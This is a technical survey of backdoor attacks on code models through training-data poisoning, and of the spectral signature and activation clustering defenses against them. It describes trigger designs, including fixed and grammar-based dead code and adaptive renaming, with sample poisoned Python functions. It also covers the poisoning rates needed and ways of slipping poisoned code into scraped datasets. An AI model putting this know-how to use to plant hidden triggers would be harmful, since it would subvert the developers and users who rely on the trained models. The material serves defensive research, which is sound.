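# Spectral Signature and Activation Clustering Defenses for Backdoored Code Models

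## How poisoned training data puts a backdoor in a code model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose, called the target. Attackers usually plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means slipping examples that pair the trigger with the target into data that somebody else will train on. Spectral signatures and activation clustering are two methods for finding those examples. Both come from research on image classifiers, and both examine the internal values that a trained model computes for its training examples, because the values for poisoned examples may differ from those of the rest. Since 2020, researchers have tried to apply these methods to code models, which are neural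 networks that read or write source code.

### Two tasks and their training data

Much of the backdoor research on code models uses two small tasks that are easy to score. In method name prediction, the model receives the body of a function without its name and predicts the name piece by piece. *code2seq* (Alon, Levy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Java method for which the correct output is the sequence "set max connections per server"; the average name in its data has about three such pieces. In code summarization, the model receives a function and writes a short English description of it. Some papers, including *code2seq*, call the naming task "code summarization", so two results under that label may concern different problems.

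Public code already contains the answers to both tasks, because every function has a name and many have a comment describing them, so researchers scrape their training data from it. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, collected about 6 million functions in six languages from public GitHub repositories, roughly 2 million of them with documentation. They kept only projects that at least one other project uses, and ranked those by popularity, measured in stars and forks. They call the dataset noisy and say they cannot know how accurately each comment describes its function. Alon and colleagues built their two larger Java datasets from the 1,000 and 9,500 projects with the most stars.

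These filters do little to keep out an attacker's code. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, list several ways to get it in: publish a repository, send a pull request (a proposed change) to a popular project, post snippets on a developer forum, or inflate a repository's star count. There is a market for fake stars. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns between July 2019 and December 2024. Most of those stars promoted short-lived phishing malware, so the study documents a means of poisoning but no actual case of it. SC World's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes a deliberate attempt to pollute training data, in which a project feeds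 code with subtle logic errors to the crawlers that gather it. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the code contains no trigger and the project aims only to make models worse.

Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch on a corpus with 0.1% poisoned data, then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. When the trigger was present, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time. Some attacks still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as the training set grows, for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If so, attackers can poison a smaller share of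 a larger dataset, which leaves a smaller minority for defenses to detect.

### A trigger operation and a target operation

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, gave the definition that later work on code models builds on. Let F be the trained model, x an input program and y its correct output. A backdoor is a pair of functions:

- a trigger operation t, which turns a program x into a slightly different program t(x);
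- a target operation r, which turns the correct output y into the output the attacker wants, r(y).

The attack success rate (ASR) is the probability that the pair works on a fresh example drawn from the data distribution D:

ASR = P₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ F(t(x)) = r(y) ]

In practice an experimenter puts the trigger into every test program and counts how often the model gives the target.

Because the target is written as an operation on y, it can be static or dynamic. A static target ignores y and is always the same. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used the method name "create entry", and Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, used "Load data" for names and a fixed sentence about loading training data for summaries. A dynamic target modifies the correct answer. In the 2020 experiments it put the word "new" in front of the right name, so the model still had to solve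 the task while the backdoor was active. These outputs are harmless stand-ins for those a real attacker might choose. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi imagine a model that begins its description of any triggered function by claiming that the function is thread safe, meaning safe to run from several threads at once. Yang and colleagues point to summaries that make malicious code sound benign to people who rely on them to find it.

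To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds pairs (t(x), r(y)) to the clean pairs (x, y). The poisoning rate ε is the share of these added pairs in the final training set. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi kept every clean example and added a poisoned copy of each with probability ε/(1 − ε), so that the copies make up a share ε of the enlarged set. Some functions therefore appear twice in the training data with different outputs, and only the trigger accounts for the difference. Ordinary training is enough to implant the backdoor, because it rewards the model for fitting all the data and the trigger is a simple pattern to learn.

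Poisoning a very small share of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned 1% of the data for a code summarization model and reached an attack success rate of 100% with every trigger they tried. The quality of the summaries on clean test functions changed by less than 10% in either direction, so a developer who checks the model only on clean functions has no reason to suspect a backdoor.

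### One function in four forms

The trigger has to leave the program working, or somebody will notice the broken code. In method name prediction, for example, the model might see a short Python function with `f` in place of its real name, where the correct answer is "total price".

```python
def f(items):
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total
```

A fixed trigger is one piece of dead code, code that never runs, which the attacker inserts unchanged into every poisoned example. This is the one from the 2020 experiments:

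```python
def f(items):
    if random() < 0: print("fail")
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total
```

`random()` returns a number between 0 and 1, so the condition is never true. Yang and colleagues used the same condition but raised an exception where the original prints a message.

A grammatical trigger is also dead code, but the attacker draws it at random from a small set of rules, a probabilistic grammar, and draws again for each example:

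```python
def f(items):
    while sin(0.41) >= 37.62: raise Exception("crash")
    total = 0
    for item in items:
        total += item.price
    return total
```

The 2020 grammar builds each trigger by picking `if` or `while`, one of five mathematical functions, one of five comparison operators, and either a print statement or an exception. These choices give 100 templates, which it fills in with random numbers and a message that may be four random letters. A check then ensures that the condition is false. Two poisoned functions will rarely contain the same trigger text, but every trigger has a numerical test that is always false, followed by a print statement or an exception.

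The last form inserts nothing and changes the names of variables:

```python
def f(items):
    stream = 0
    for cache in items:
        stream += cache.price
    return stream
```

The names here are invented for illustration. In AFRAIDOOR, Yang and colleagues' attack, an algorithm computes new names for each program separately, choosing ones that push a model towards the target. This trigger is adaptive because it has no fixed text and no fixed place in the function. Renaming alone does not make a trigger adaptive, and Le and colleagues classify a trigger as fixed if the attacker always renames to the same word.

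### Why tests and compilers miss the trigger

All four versions return the same result, so a test suite that passes on the first passes on the others. Compilers remove dead code only where a simple analysis can prove that it is dead. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that the clang compiler, at its highest optimization level, cannot determine that `sin(x) < -2` is always false. JBMC, a Java verification tool that uses a logic solver, also fails to prove it.

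Ye and colleagues argue that defenders can strip inserted dead code with reachability analysis, checks for unused variables and code review, and can undo identifier triggers by renaming all variables across the dataset to a standard scheme. How easily dead code can be found depends partly on the trigger. Their example is `if(1<0)`, which any tool can decide, but dead code guarded by mathematical conditions is designed to defeat such tools. A defender could write a rule against impossible comparisons, but would need to know what to look for. The renaming argument is stronger because renaming works without knowledge of the trigger. However, it removes the names developers choose, which carry much of the meaning that code models learn from. It also fails against the attack that Ye and colleagues propose, which replaces a common construction with a rarer equivalent, such as a `while` loop in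 place of a `for` loop.

### The models and their internal vectors

The detectors examine a model's internal computations, so its architecture matters. Nearly all the models in the early experiments have an encoder, which turns the program into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The recurrent sequence-to-sequence (seq2seq) model is the simplest. It reads a program one token at a time, in order, and updates an internal state with each token. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used a two-layer version that reads in both directions.

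The model code2seq parses the program into a syntax tree rather than reading it as a string. The tree's leaves are names and values, and its inner nodes are constructions such as loops and declarations. The model then samples up to a few hundred paths between leaves and encodes each path as a separate vector.

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced CodeBERT, a model with 125 million parameters that uses the Transformer architecture, as today's large language models do. It learned from the CodeSearchNet functions and their documentation, largely by filling in hidden tokens. CodeBERT has only an encoder, so it needs a decoder to generate text. Yang and colleagues added a six-layer decoder with random starting weights.

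CodeT5 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a Transformer pretrained with both an encoder and a decoder. In one of its pretraining tasks, the model recovers masked identifiers, the names that programmers gave to variables and functions. PLBART, a third pretrained model in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, also has an encoder and a decoder. Those experiments start from the published weights of all three models and poison only the smaller dataset used to fine-tune them for the task.

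The encoder produces a set of vectors z₁, …, zₙ for each program, one per token in a seq2seq model or a Transformer and one per path in code2seq. Detectors need a more compact representation, and the phrase "encoder output" covers several ways of getting one. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used the encoder's final state for seq2seq and the average of all path vectors for code2seq. If a program has two hundred paths, the two or three that pass through dead code have little effect on the average.

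The decoder does not weigh all these vectors equally. At each output step t it compares its current state hₜ with every zᵢ and gives each a weight, a mechanism known as attention. The context vector is the weighted sum:

αᵗ = softmax(hₜ Wₐ z),  cₜ = Σᵢ αᵢᵗ zᵢ

Here Wₐ is a learned matrix, and softmax turns the raw comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1. For each program, the model computes one context vector per output token, so a three-word method name gives three. If the model has learned to produce "create entry" whenever it sees the dead code, the decoder should attend to the dead code while it writes those words, and the context vectors should contain more information about the trigger than an average does.

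### What the defender has and does

Yang and colleagues divide the attack into three stages: the attacker poisons public data, a developer trains a model on it, and the attacker sends triggered inputs to the deployed model. The attacker has no access to the training process and does not know which model the developer will choose. The developer, who is the defender here, has the whole dataset and can train on it as often as the budget allows, but does not know the trigger, the target or whether the data is poisoned. A defender who downloads a trained model without its training data is worse off, because there are no examples to inspect. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned model checkpoints, as well as poisoned datasets, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

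With the dataset in hand, the defender can follow a routine of four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data, backdoor and all.
2. Run every training example through it, record its representation (the vector of internal values) and use that to score or sort the examples by how suspicious they look.
3. Remove the most suspicious examples.
4. Train a new model on what remains.

Both defenses start by training a model on the poisoned data, because a model would be expected to represent triggered programs differently only if it has learned the trigger. Spectral signatures then ranks examples by how far their representations lie from the average in certain directions, while activation clustering splits the examples into groups.

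In the third step, the defender must decide how many examples to remove. The number is usually set at 1.5 times ε, the poisoning rate, which the defender does not know. Le and colleagues call it impractical to assume that the defender knows ε, and remove a fixed percentage of the dataset instead. Most published results still come from detectors that were given the true poisoning rate, so they describe a defender with better information than a real one would have.

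Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector removes. Suppose 20,000 of 400,000 training examples are poisoned, so ε is 5%, and the defender discards 7.5% of the set, or 30,000 examples. With perfect recall, the discarded examples include all 20,000 poisoned ones and 10,000 clean ones. A detector that picked at random would have a recall of 7.5%.

Yang and colleagues define their "detection success rate" as the number of poisoned examples found divided by the number of examples removed, which is precision. At a removal fraction of 1.5ε, where ε is the fraction of examples that are poisoned, precision cannot exceed two thirds. Some of their figures at that setting are above 99%, so those figures must be recall, the share of all poisoned examples that were found.

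A backdoor can remain even when the detector has high recall. At 90% recall in the example above, 2,000 poisoned functions stay in the training set, and only the fourth step can show whether they are enough to implant the backdoor. The attack success rate of the retrained model is called the attack success rate under defense (ASR-D). Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi measure it on all triggered test inputs. Yang and colleagues also run the detector on the test inputs, and count an attack as successful only if the detector misses the input and the retrained model then gives the target. Both measures require another full training run for each detector setting, and Le and colleagues observe that earlier studies chose their settings by recall alone to avoid the extra training.

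## How spectral signatures and activation clustering find poisoned examples

Both detectors date from 2018 and were designed for classifiers, models that assign each input one label from a short fixed list. An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake cars for cats adds a small mark to some pictures of cars and labels them "cat". The training examples labelled "cat" then include many real cats and a few marked cars. Both methods search each label's examples separately for a small group that differs from the rest.

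### Spectral signatures step by step

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, set out this procedure:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take the n examples that carry one label and compute a representation R(xᵢ) for each, a vector of d numbers from one of the network's later layers.
3. Compute the average representation R̂, subtract it from each vector, and stack the results as the rows of an n × d matrix M.
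4. Find v, the top right singular vector of M.
5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks the attacker could have poisoned.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The vector v is the direction in representation space along which the centred examples vary most. It is the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix, also called their first principal component. The score measures how far an example lies from the average along v, on either side.

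Tran and colleagues measure ε as a share of one label. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, so 250 poisoned images make up 5% of a label but only about 0.5% of the training set. Papers on code models usually give ε as a share of the whole training set, so their percentages are not directly comparable with Tran's. The procedure also discards many clean images if the defender does not know which label the attacker chose. With 250 as the suspected number, step 6 removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 images to catch 250.

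### Why poisoning adds variance in one direction

Let D be the distribution of clean representations for a label and W the distribution of poisoned ones. The defender sees the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, which has mean μ_F. Tran and colleagues call D and W ε-spectrally separable, for ε below one half, if some cut-off t > 0 satisfies both

Pr over X∼D of |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t is less than ε, and

Pr over X∼W of |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t is less than ε,

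where v is the top eigenvector of the covariance of F. In words, few clean examples lie beyond the cut-off along v, and few poisoned examples fall short of it. Ranking examples by their distance along v then puts nearly all the poisoned ones near the top.

For this to happen, v has to point roughly from the clean group towards the poisoned one. Write Δ for the difference between the two means. The mean of the mixture lies close to the clean group, at a distance ε‖Δ‖ from its centre and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the centre of the poisoned group. Each group's offset, squared and weighted by the group's share, adds to the variance along the line between them:

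(1 − ε) · ε²‖Δ‖² + ε · (1 − ε)²‖Δ‖² = ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

The full covariance is Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ. Through the last term, poisoning adds variance only along Δ. Whether v aligns with Δ depends on how much the clean examples already vary in other directions.

As an invented example, suppose clean programs have a variance of 1 along the direction in which the trigger moves a program, and a variance of 2 along a natural direction such as function length. The trigger shifts a poisoned program by 5 units and does not affect its length, and poisoned programs otherwise vary as much as clean ones. If a fraction ε of the programs is poisoned, the variance along the trigger direction is 1 + 25ε(1 − ε).

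| Poisoning rate ε | Variance along the trigger direction | Variance along function length | Direction of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.12 | 2 | function length |
| 1% | 1.25 | 2 | function length |
| 5% | 2.19 | 2 | trigger |
| 10% | 3.25 | 2 | trigger |

At a 5% poisoning rate, the trigger direction has slightly more variance than the function-length direction, so v points along the trigger, and scores average about 23.6 for poisoned programs and 1.1 for clean ones. The two directions have equal variance at a rate of about 4.2%. At 1%, v points along function length. Poisoned and clean programs don't differ in length, so their scores are similar, and removing the top-scoring 1.5% of programs catches only about 1.5% of the poisoned ones, the same as removing programs at random.

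The poisoned programs are just as far from the clean ones at a 1% poisoning rate as at 5%, but at 1% they are too few to determine the direction of greatest variance. The defender therefore scores every program along the wrong direction. Scoring with the top two singular vectors would include the trigger direction, which is why later work on code models uses the top k.

Tran and colleagues also prove a general guarantee. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

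‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the groups are ε-spectrally separable. The proof compares two bounds on the variance along v. Because v is the direction of greatest variance, that variance is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². It is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩², since the spread within the groups contributes no more than σ². Together the bounds force ⟨v, Δ⟩² to be at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², so v must point largely along Δ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, then keeps the two groups apart along v.

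The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the invented case at 5%, it would require a shift of about 15.5, three times the shift that was enough. Tran and colleagues say the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary. The dependence on ε is more informative. The required shift grows as 1/√ε, so a poisoning rate a hundred times lower calls for a shift ten times as large. In their version for finite datasets, the number of examples must also grow roughly in proportion to d/ε, so the guarantee needs many more examples when representation vectors are long and poisoning rates are low.

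### Spectral signatures on images

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Tran and colleagues marked images with a single pixel or a small X or L shape, relabelled them, and trained a ResNet, a standard image classifier. The singular values of the centred representations changed much as the derivation predicts, with one new dominant direction appearing above the old ones. When they added marked planes to the images labelled "bird", the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, and the second-largest became 1,207, close to the old largest. When they added marked cars to the images labelled "cat", the largest rose from 1,017 to 1,884, and the second-largest became 1,031.

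With 500 poisoned images (10% of a label), the ResNet runs typically left none or a handful in the training set, and the retrained network misclassified marked test images about as often as a network that had never been trained on poison. With 250, removal worked better when the network had learned the backdoor well. At most one poisoned image remained in the runs where the attack had succeeded on more than 95% of marked test images, while between 1 and 57 remained where it had succeeded on fewer than 90%. A detector can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding every poisoned image. Even in the worst run, with 57 left, retraining cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

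The same method failed at similar rates in another study. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) relabelled trucks with a single altered pixel as deer, again on CIFAR-10. With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures cut the attack's success from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, success fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the detector removed clean deer images and left poisoned ones in place. In this experiment, the backdoor worked and the detector failed when there were between about 64 and about 256 poisoned images.

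Hayase and colleagues find that the defense fails for the same reason as in the invented case, because the clean images vary much more along the top direction than along the one that separates them from the poisoned images. Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that clean examples have equal variance in every direction. In the invented case, whitening would reduce the variance of function length to 1, so the trigger direction, with a variance of 1.25, would become the top direction even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

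The defender has to estimate the clean variance from data that contains the poison. Rescaling by an ordinary estimate evens out the poison's extra variance as well. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that after such whitening all directions are equivalent, so the top one is effectively random. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, which a small share of bad data cannot move far, together with a different outlier score. Their method reduced the attack's success rate to 0.1% or less at all three poisoning levels. However, it needs many examples per dimension, so they had to compress the 4,096-dimensional representations first.

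### Activation clustering step by step

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from a different intuition. A poisoned network gives a marked car and a real cat the same answer for different reasons: it responds to cat features in one case, and to car features plus the mark in the other. The difference should be visible in the network's activations, the outputs of its individual neurons. The procedure is:

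1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer as one long vector.
3. Group the vectors by label.
4. Within each label, reduce the vectors to 10 numbers each with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that are statistically independent of one another.
5. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, which chooses two centres so that the total squared distance from each example to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
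6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned, then repair the model.

Step 4 reduces the number of dimensions because distances become uninformative when there are very many. Chen and colleagues found that ICA worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance, and that 6, 10 or 14 components gave roughly equal results. Using only the last hidden layer improved detection on one dataset, presumably because earlier layers encode low-level features that add noise. The paper's prose groups examples by label, while its pseudocode groups them by the trained network's predicted class. These groups are mostly the same once the network fits its training data.

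K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contains poison, so the method depends on step 6. "Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" proposes three tests for that step.

Exclusionary reclassification takes the most compute of activation clustering's tests for a poisoned cluster. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the excluded examples. The network should give most legitimate examples their existing label, but it should assign poisoned ones to their original class because it never learned the backdoor. The score is l/p, where l is the number of examples classified as their existing label and p is the number classified as the most common other class. A score below 1 marks the cluster as poisoned.

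Comparing cluster sizes requires no retraining. If an attacker has poisoned 15% of the examples with a given label, one cluster should hold about 15% of them, whereas clean data should split more evenly. A defender who believes attackers could poison at most a certain share of a label's examples can flag any cluster smaller than that share.

The silhouette score measures how much closer the examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. A high score means two clusters fit the data well, so the smaller one is suspect. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

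They also suggest that a person inspect each cluster before the defender acts on it. The inspector can look at the average picture of an image cluster, or use a topic model to list the characteristic words of a text cluster. In their film-review experiment, the main topics of the smaller cluster of supposedly negative reviews included "good", "fun" and the trigger word.

### Activation clustering on digits, road signs and film reviews

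Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (LISA) and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The triggers were a pattern of inverted pixels in a corner, an image of a sticky note on a stop sign, and the word "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review labelled negative. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, k-means clustering of the activations put 99.97% of the examples in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. On the signs and the reviews, the method separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly.

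Of the tests for judging clusters, only exclusionary reclassification was fully reliable, and it requires another training run. It gave poisoned clusters scores of 0.13 or lower and clean ones 3.5 or higher, so the threshold of 1 always separated them. Cluster size was more ambiguous because some clean digit classes split 70/30, much like the warning-sign class, where the attacker had poisoned 30% of the examples. Silhouette scores also overlapped, with two poisoned classes scoring 0.10 and 0.09 and clean classes scoring up to 0.11.

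To repair the model, the defender can give the poisoned examples their true label and continue training. On digits, this took 14 epochs (passes over the data), compared with 80 for training from scratch, and error rates that had been above 30% fell below 2%.

These results come from heavily poisoned classes. In no experiment was the poisoned share of the target class below 10%, and on the traffic signs a share that low failed to implant a backdoor at all. K-means has trouble with small minorities for the same reason that the top singular vector does. Splitting off the poisoned group reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre by ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², the quantity derived above. In the invented case at 5%, that is 1.19. If function length follows a bell curve, cutting the whole set in half by length reduces the average by 2/π times its variance, or 1.27. Plain k-means therefore does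 better by splitting mainly on length, which leaves the poisoned programs mixed with clean ones, although spectral signatures would find them at this rate. At 10%, separating the poison is worth 2.25 and wins easily. (ICA usually rescales the directions first, so the break-even rate of the full method is different.)

Hayase and colleagues tested a simplified version of activation clustering, using plain k-means on the representations without ICA, and specified which cluster to remove examples from. With 500 poisoned images, where spectral signatures succeeded, 82.0% of attacks still worked after this defense. With 250, 90.4% still worked.

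### How later descriptions differ from the originals

Readers who know activation clustering only from the code-model literature may know a different algorithm from the original. Yang and colleagues reduced each vector to three dimensions with PCA, which they describe as the original method's setting. In the original method, however, Chen and colleagues used ICA with ten components, and used three principal components only in their plots. Yang and colleagues also clustered all their training examples at once, without grouping them by label. Their input vectors were flattened encoder outputs of 256 positions by 748 values, or 191,488 numbers per program.

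Replacing ICA with PCA could matter a great deal because PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, so at a low poisoning rate it may discard the trigger direction before clustering. A poor result from this variant is therefore weak evidence against the method Chen and colleagues tested.

Software packages also implement activation clustering differently. *training filtering*, a documentation page of the TrojanZoo toolkit, lists defaults that match the original: ten dimensions, two clusters and a fast form of ICA. BackdoorBench, a benchmark that many image papers use, reduces dimensions with PCA instead. Two papers that report results for "activation clustering" may therefore have run different procedures.

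The written algorithm for spectral signatures changed less. Le and colleagues restate it label by label, as in the original. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had to remove the loop over labels because the tasks they study have no labels to loop over. In their version, the defender computes one mean and one matrix for the whole training set.

### What the methods take from image classification

Besides saving computation, comparing examples within a label helps both detectors by raising the share of poison in the set they inspect. For example, 250 poisoned images that make up 5% of a CIFAR-10 label are only 0.5% of the pooled data, a rate at which a single vector fails in the invented case. It also removes the largest natural differences, those between labels, because the detector compares cats only with other cats.

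Differences within a label can still mislead a detector. Two NeurIPS 2018 reviewers of the spectral signatures paper worried that a detector might mistake the bears, dogs and cats in a label such as "mammals" for clean and poisoned groups. In a modest test in the final paper, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one label, "pets", and added marked cars. The detector removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. Chen and colleagues likewise merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy.

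Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because of how the network is trained. Learning to classify cars and pets pushes it to represent the two classes differently, but does little to make it separate cats from dogs, which share a label. If they are right, classification training itself suppresses the natural variation within a class that would otherwise hide the poisoned examples.

Grouping by output works poorly for models that write names or summaries, because few functions share the same output and many groups would have a single member. A static target would put the poisoned functions in one group, but they would probably outnumber the clean functions there, and separability is defined only for a poisoned minority. A dynamic target would scatter them across groups. The defender therefore has to pool the whole dataset, which makes the poisoned share smaller than in a classifier.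 Clean variance should also be larger, because a model that must produce a different name for each function is likely to keep their representations far apart.

Activation clustering also loses one of its tests, exclusionary reclassification, which counts how many examples return to their source class, because a poisoned function has no source class. A defender could compare the retrained model's output with the recorded output, but would have to decide how different two summaries can be before they count as a mismatch.

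Both methods also require the defender to choose where in the network to read the representation. In a classifier, the layers just before the output are the natural choice because all the information used to produce the single answer passes through them. Tran and colleagues found that several late layers worked and reported the one from which their method removed the most poisoned images on average. A defender who does not know which images are poisoned could not choose a layer this way. An encoder-decoder model has no equivalent layer, and a detector can give different results depending on whether the defender reads encoder outputs or context vectors.

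Both methods were also designed with simple triggers in mind, such as a pixel, a small shape, a sticky note or one odd word. A trigger that looks the same every time should shift all poisoned examples in the same direction, giving the single shift Δ that the derivation requires. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks on four image datasets and found that simple fixed patches and blended patterns leave large traces in a model's representations, while attacks designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones leave small traces but succeed less consistently. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the fixed patch succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 test images and on 87% to 99.8% in the other three datasets.

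Dead code is a larger and more varied change than a pixel, and some code triggers differ from one example to the next, so there may be no single shift to find. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi report that the image version of spectral signatures did not work satisfactorily when applied directly to their poisoned programs.

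## The first port: code2seq and a recurrent model on method name prediction

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi adapted spectral signatures to programs by changing which internal vectors the detector uses and how many singular vectors it scores them with. They tested this version on method name prediction in a paper released in 2020 and published at ICPR in 2022. They did not try activation clustering.

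### Two datasets, two models, four backdoors

The Java dataset, java-small, has 489,600 training functions. Alon and colleagues built it from 11 large projects and held back one for validation and another for testing, so a model has to name functions from a codebase it has never seen. The Python dataset, csn-python, is the Python part of CodeSearchNet and has 408,200 training functions.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi trained two models on this data for ten epochs each. One was code2seq with its original settings, and the other was the two-layer recurrent model, a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) with 512 units. They scored the predicted names with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when a model predicts wrong pieces of a name or misses correct ones. On clean Java data, code2seq scored 42.0 and the BiLSTM 36.4. On Python, the BiLSTM did better, scoring 26.7 to code2seq's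 18.1.

Two triggers (fixed and grammatical dead code) and two targets (a static one, "create entry", and one that puts "new" in front of the usual name) give four kinds of backdoor. The static target was easy to plant. With 1% of the data poisoned, attack success was above 93% in every setting except code2seq on Python with the grammatical trigger, where it was 78.0%. Grammatical triggers worked almost as well as fixed ones, which surprised the two researchers because the model has to learn a family of snippets instead of a single one.

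The dynamic target was much harder. The attack succeeded on 26% to 29% of triggered Java functions at a poisoning rate of 5%, and on 59% to 70% at 10%. On Python, its success rate never exceeded 19% at either poisoning rate. The paper counts a dynamic attack as successful when the output is exactly "new" followed by the name the same model predicts for the function without the trigger, even if that name is wrong. If the model adds "new" but the dead code also changes one later word, the attack counts as a failure, so the success rate can understate how well the model has learned the trigger.

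### Which vectors the detector reads

The detector needs a vector R(x) for each program x. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi settled on two options:

- **Encoder output.** This is a single vector per program: the final state for the BiLSTM, the path average for code2seq.
- **Context vectors.** A program has several of these, so the detector pools the context vectors of all programs, computes the average and the singular vectors from this pool, and scores each vector separately. The program's outlier score is that of its highest-scoring context vector.

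Taking the maximum matters because a trigger may affect only one output token. They also tried several alternatives on the Java BiLSTM. The table gives the detector's recall, in percent, when it discards 1.5ε of the data, next to the recall from discarding the same amount at random.

| Representation | Static, fixed, 5% | Static, grammatical, 5% | Dynamic, fixed, 10% | Dynamic, grammatical, 10% |
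|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding at random | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 15 |
| Average of the input token embeddings | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Encoder output | 100 | 99.99 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Context vectors, highest score | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 93.7 |
| Average context vector | 100 | 99.99 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoder states | 100 | 99.99 | 24.0 | 53.0 |
| Average decoder state | 100 | 99.99 | 29.0 | 37.6 |

Token embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each word before any further processing, separate poisoned programs from clean ones worse than chance. Counting the words in each program also failed, as raw pixels had for Tran and colleagues. The detector needs the later layers, where the model has combined the dead code's tokens into a feature that predicts the output.

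Averaging the context vectors works for static targets and fails completely for dynamic ones. This is probably because the static target, "create entry", replaces the whole name, so every context vector of a poisoned example reflects the trigger. With a dynamic target, only the first token, "new", depends on the trigger. The remaining tokens depend on the same information as in a clean function, so an average over four tokens is mostly ordinary context.

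### Scoring along the top k directions

The original method scores each example along one direction, the top right singular vector. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that this was often too little and used the top k vectors v₁, …, vₖ, which they stack as the rows of a k × d matrix V. The new score is

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖₂ = √( Σᵢ ((R(x) − R̂) · vᵢ)² )

which is the length of the centred representation once everything outside those k directions is dropped. For context vectors, the same formula applies to each vector before the detector takes the maximum. With k = 1 the ranking is the same as in the original. With k equal to d, the full number of dimensions, the score is just the distance from the average.

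In the invented example from the previous section, the top vector at a poisoning rate of 1% pointed along function length and missed the trigger. With k = 2, the score includes both directions. The squared score averages about 27.5 for poisoned programs and 3.0 for clean ones, so the detector now succeeds at that rate.

Each direction added by a larger k also adds the natural variation of clean programs to every score. Suppose there were nine natural directions with a variance of 4 each, and k = 10 just reached the trigger direction. Squared scores would average 61.5 for poisoned programs and 37 for clean ones, but the clean scores would have a standard deviation of about 17 (if the variation follows a bell curve). With 1% of the programs poisoned, the top 1.5% of scores would contain only about one in eight of the poisoned ones. The detector would fail even with the trigger direction included,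 because variation in the other nine would hide the difference. At the extreme, where the score is the plain length of the representation vector, Tran and colleagues had already found substantial overlap between clean and poisoned images.

This fits Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's results when they varied k. With context vectors, recall was often low at k = 1 and rose sharply with more vectors, but it did not keep rising, and in some settings it fell at larger k. They used k = 10 for all their main results as a compromise between computation and performance. Le and colleagues later tested whether that default works well.

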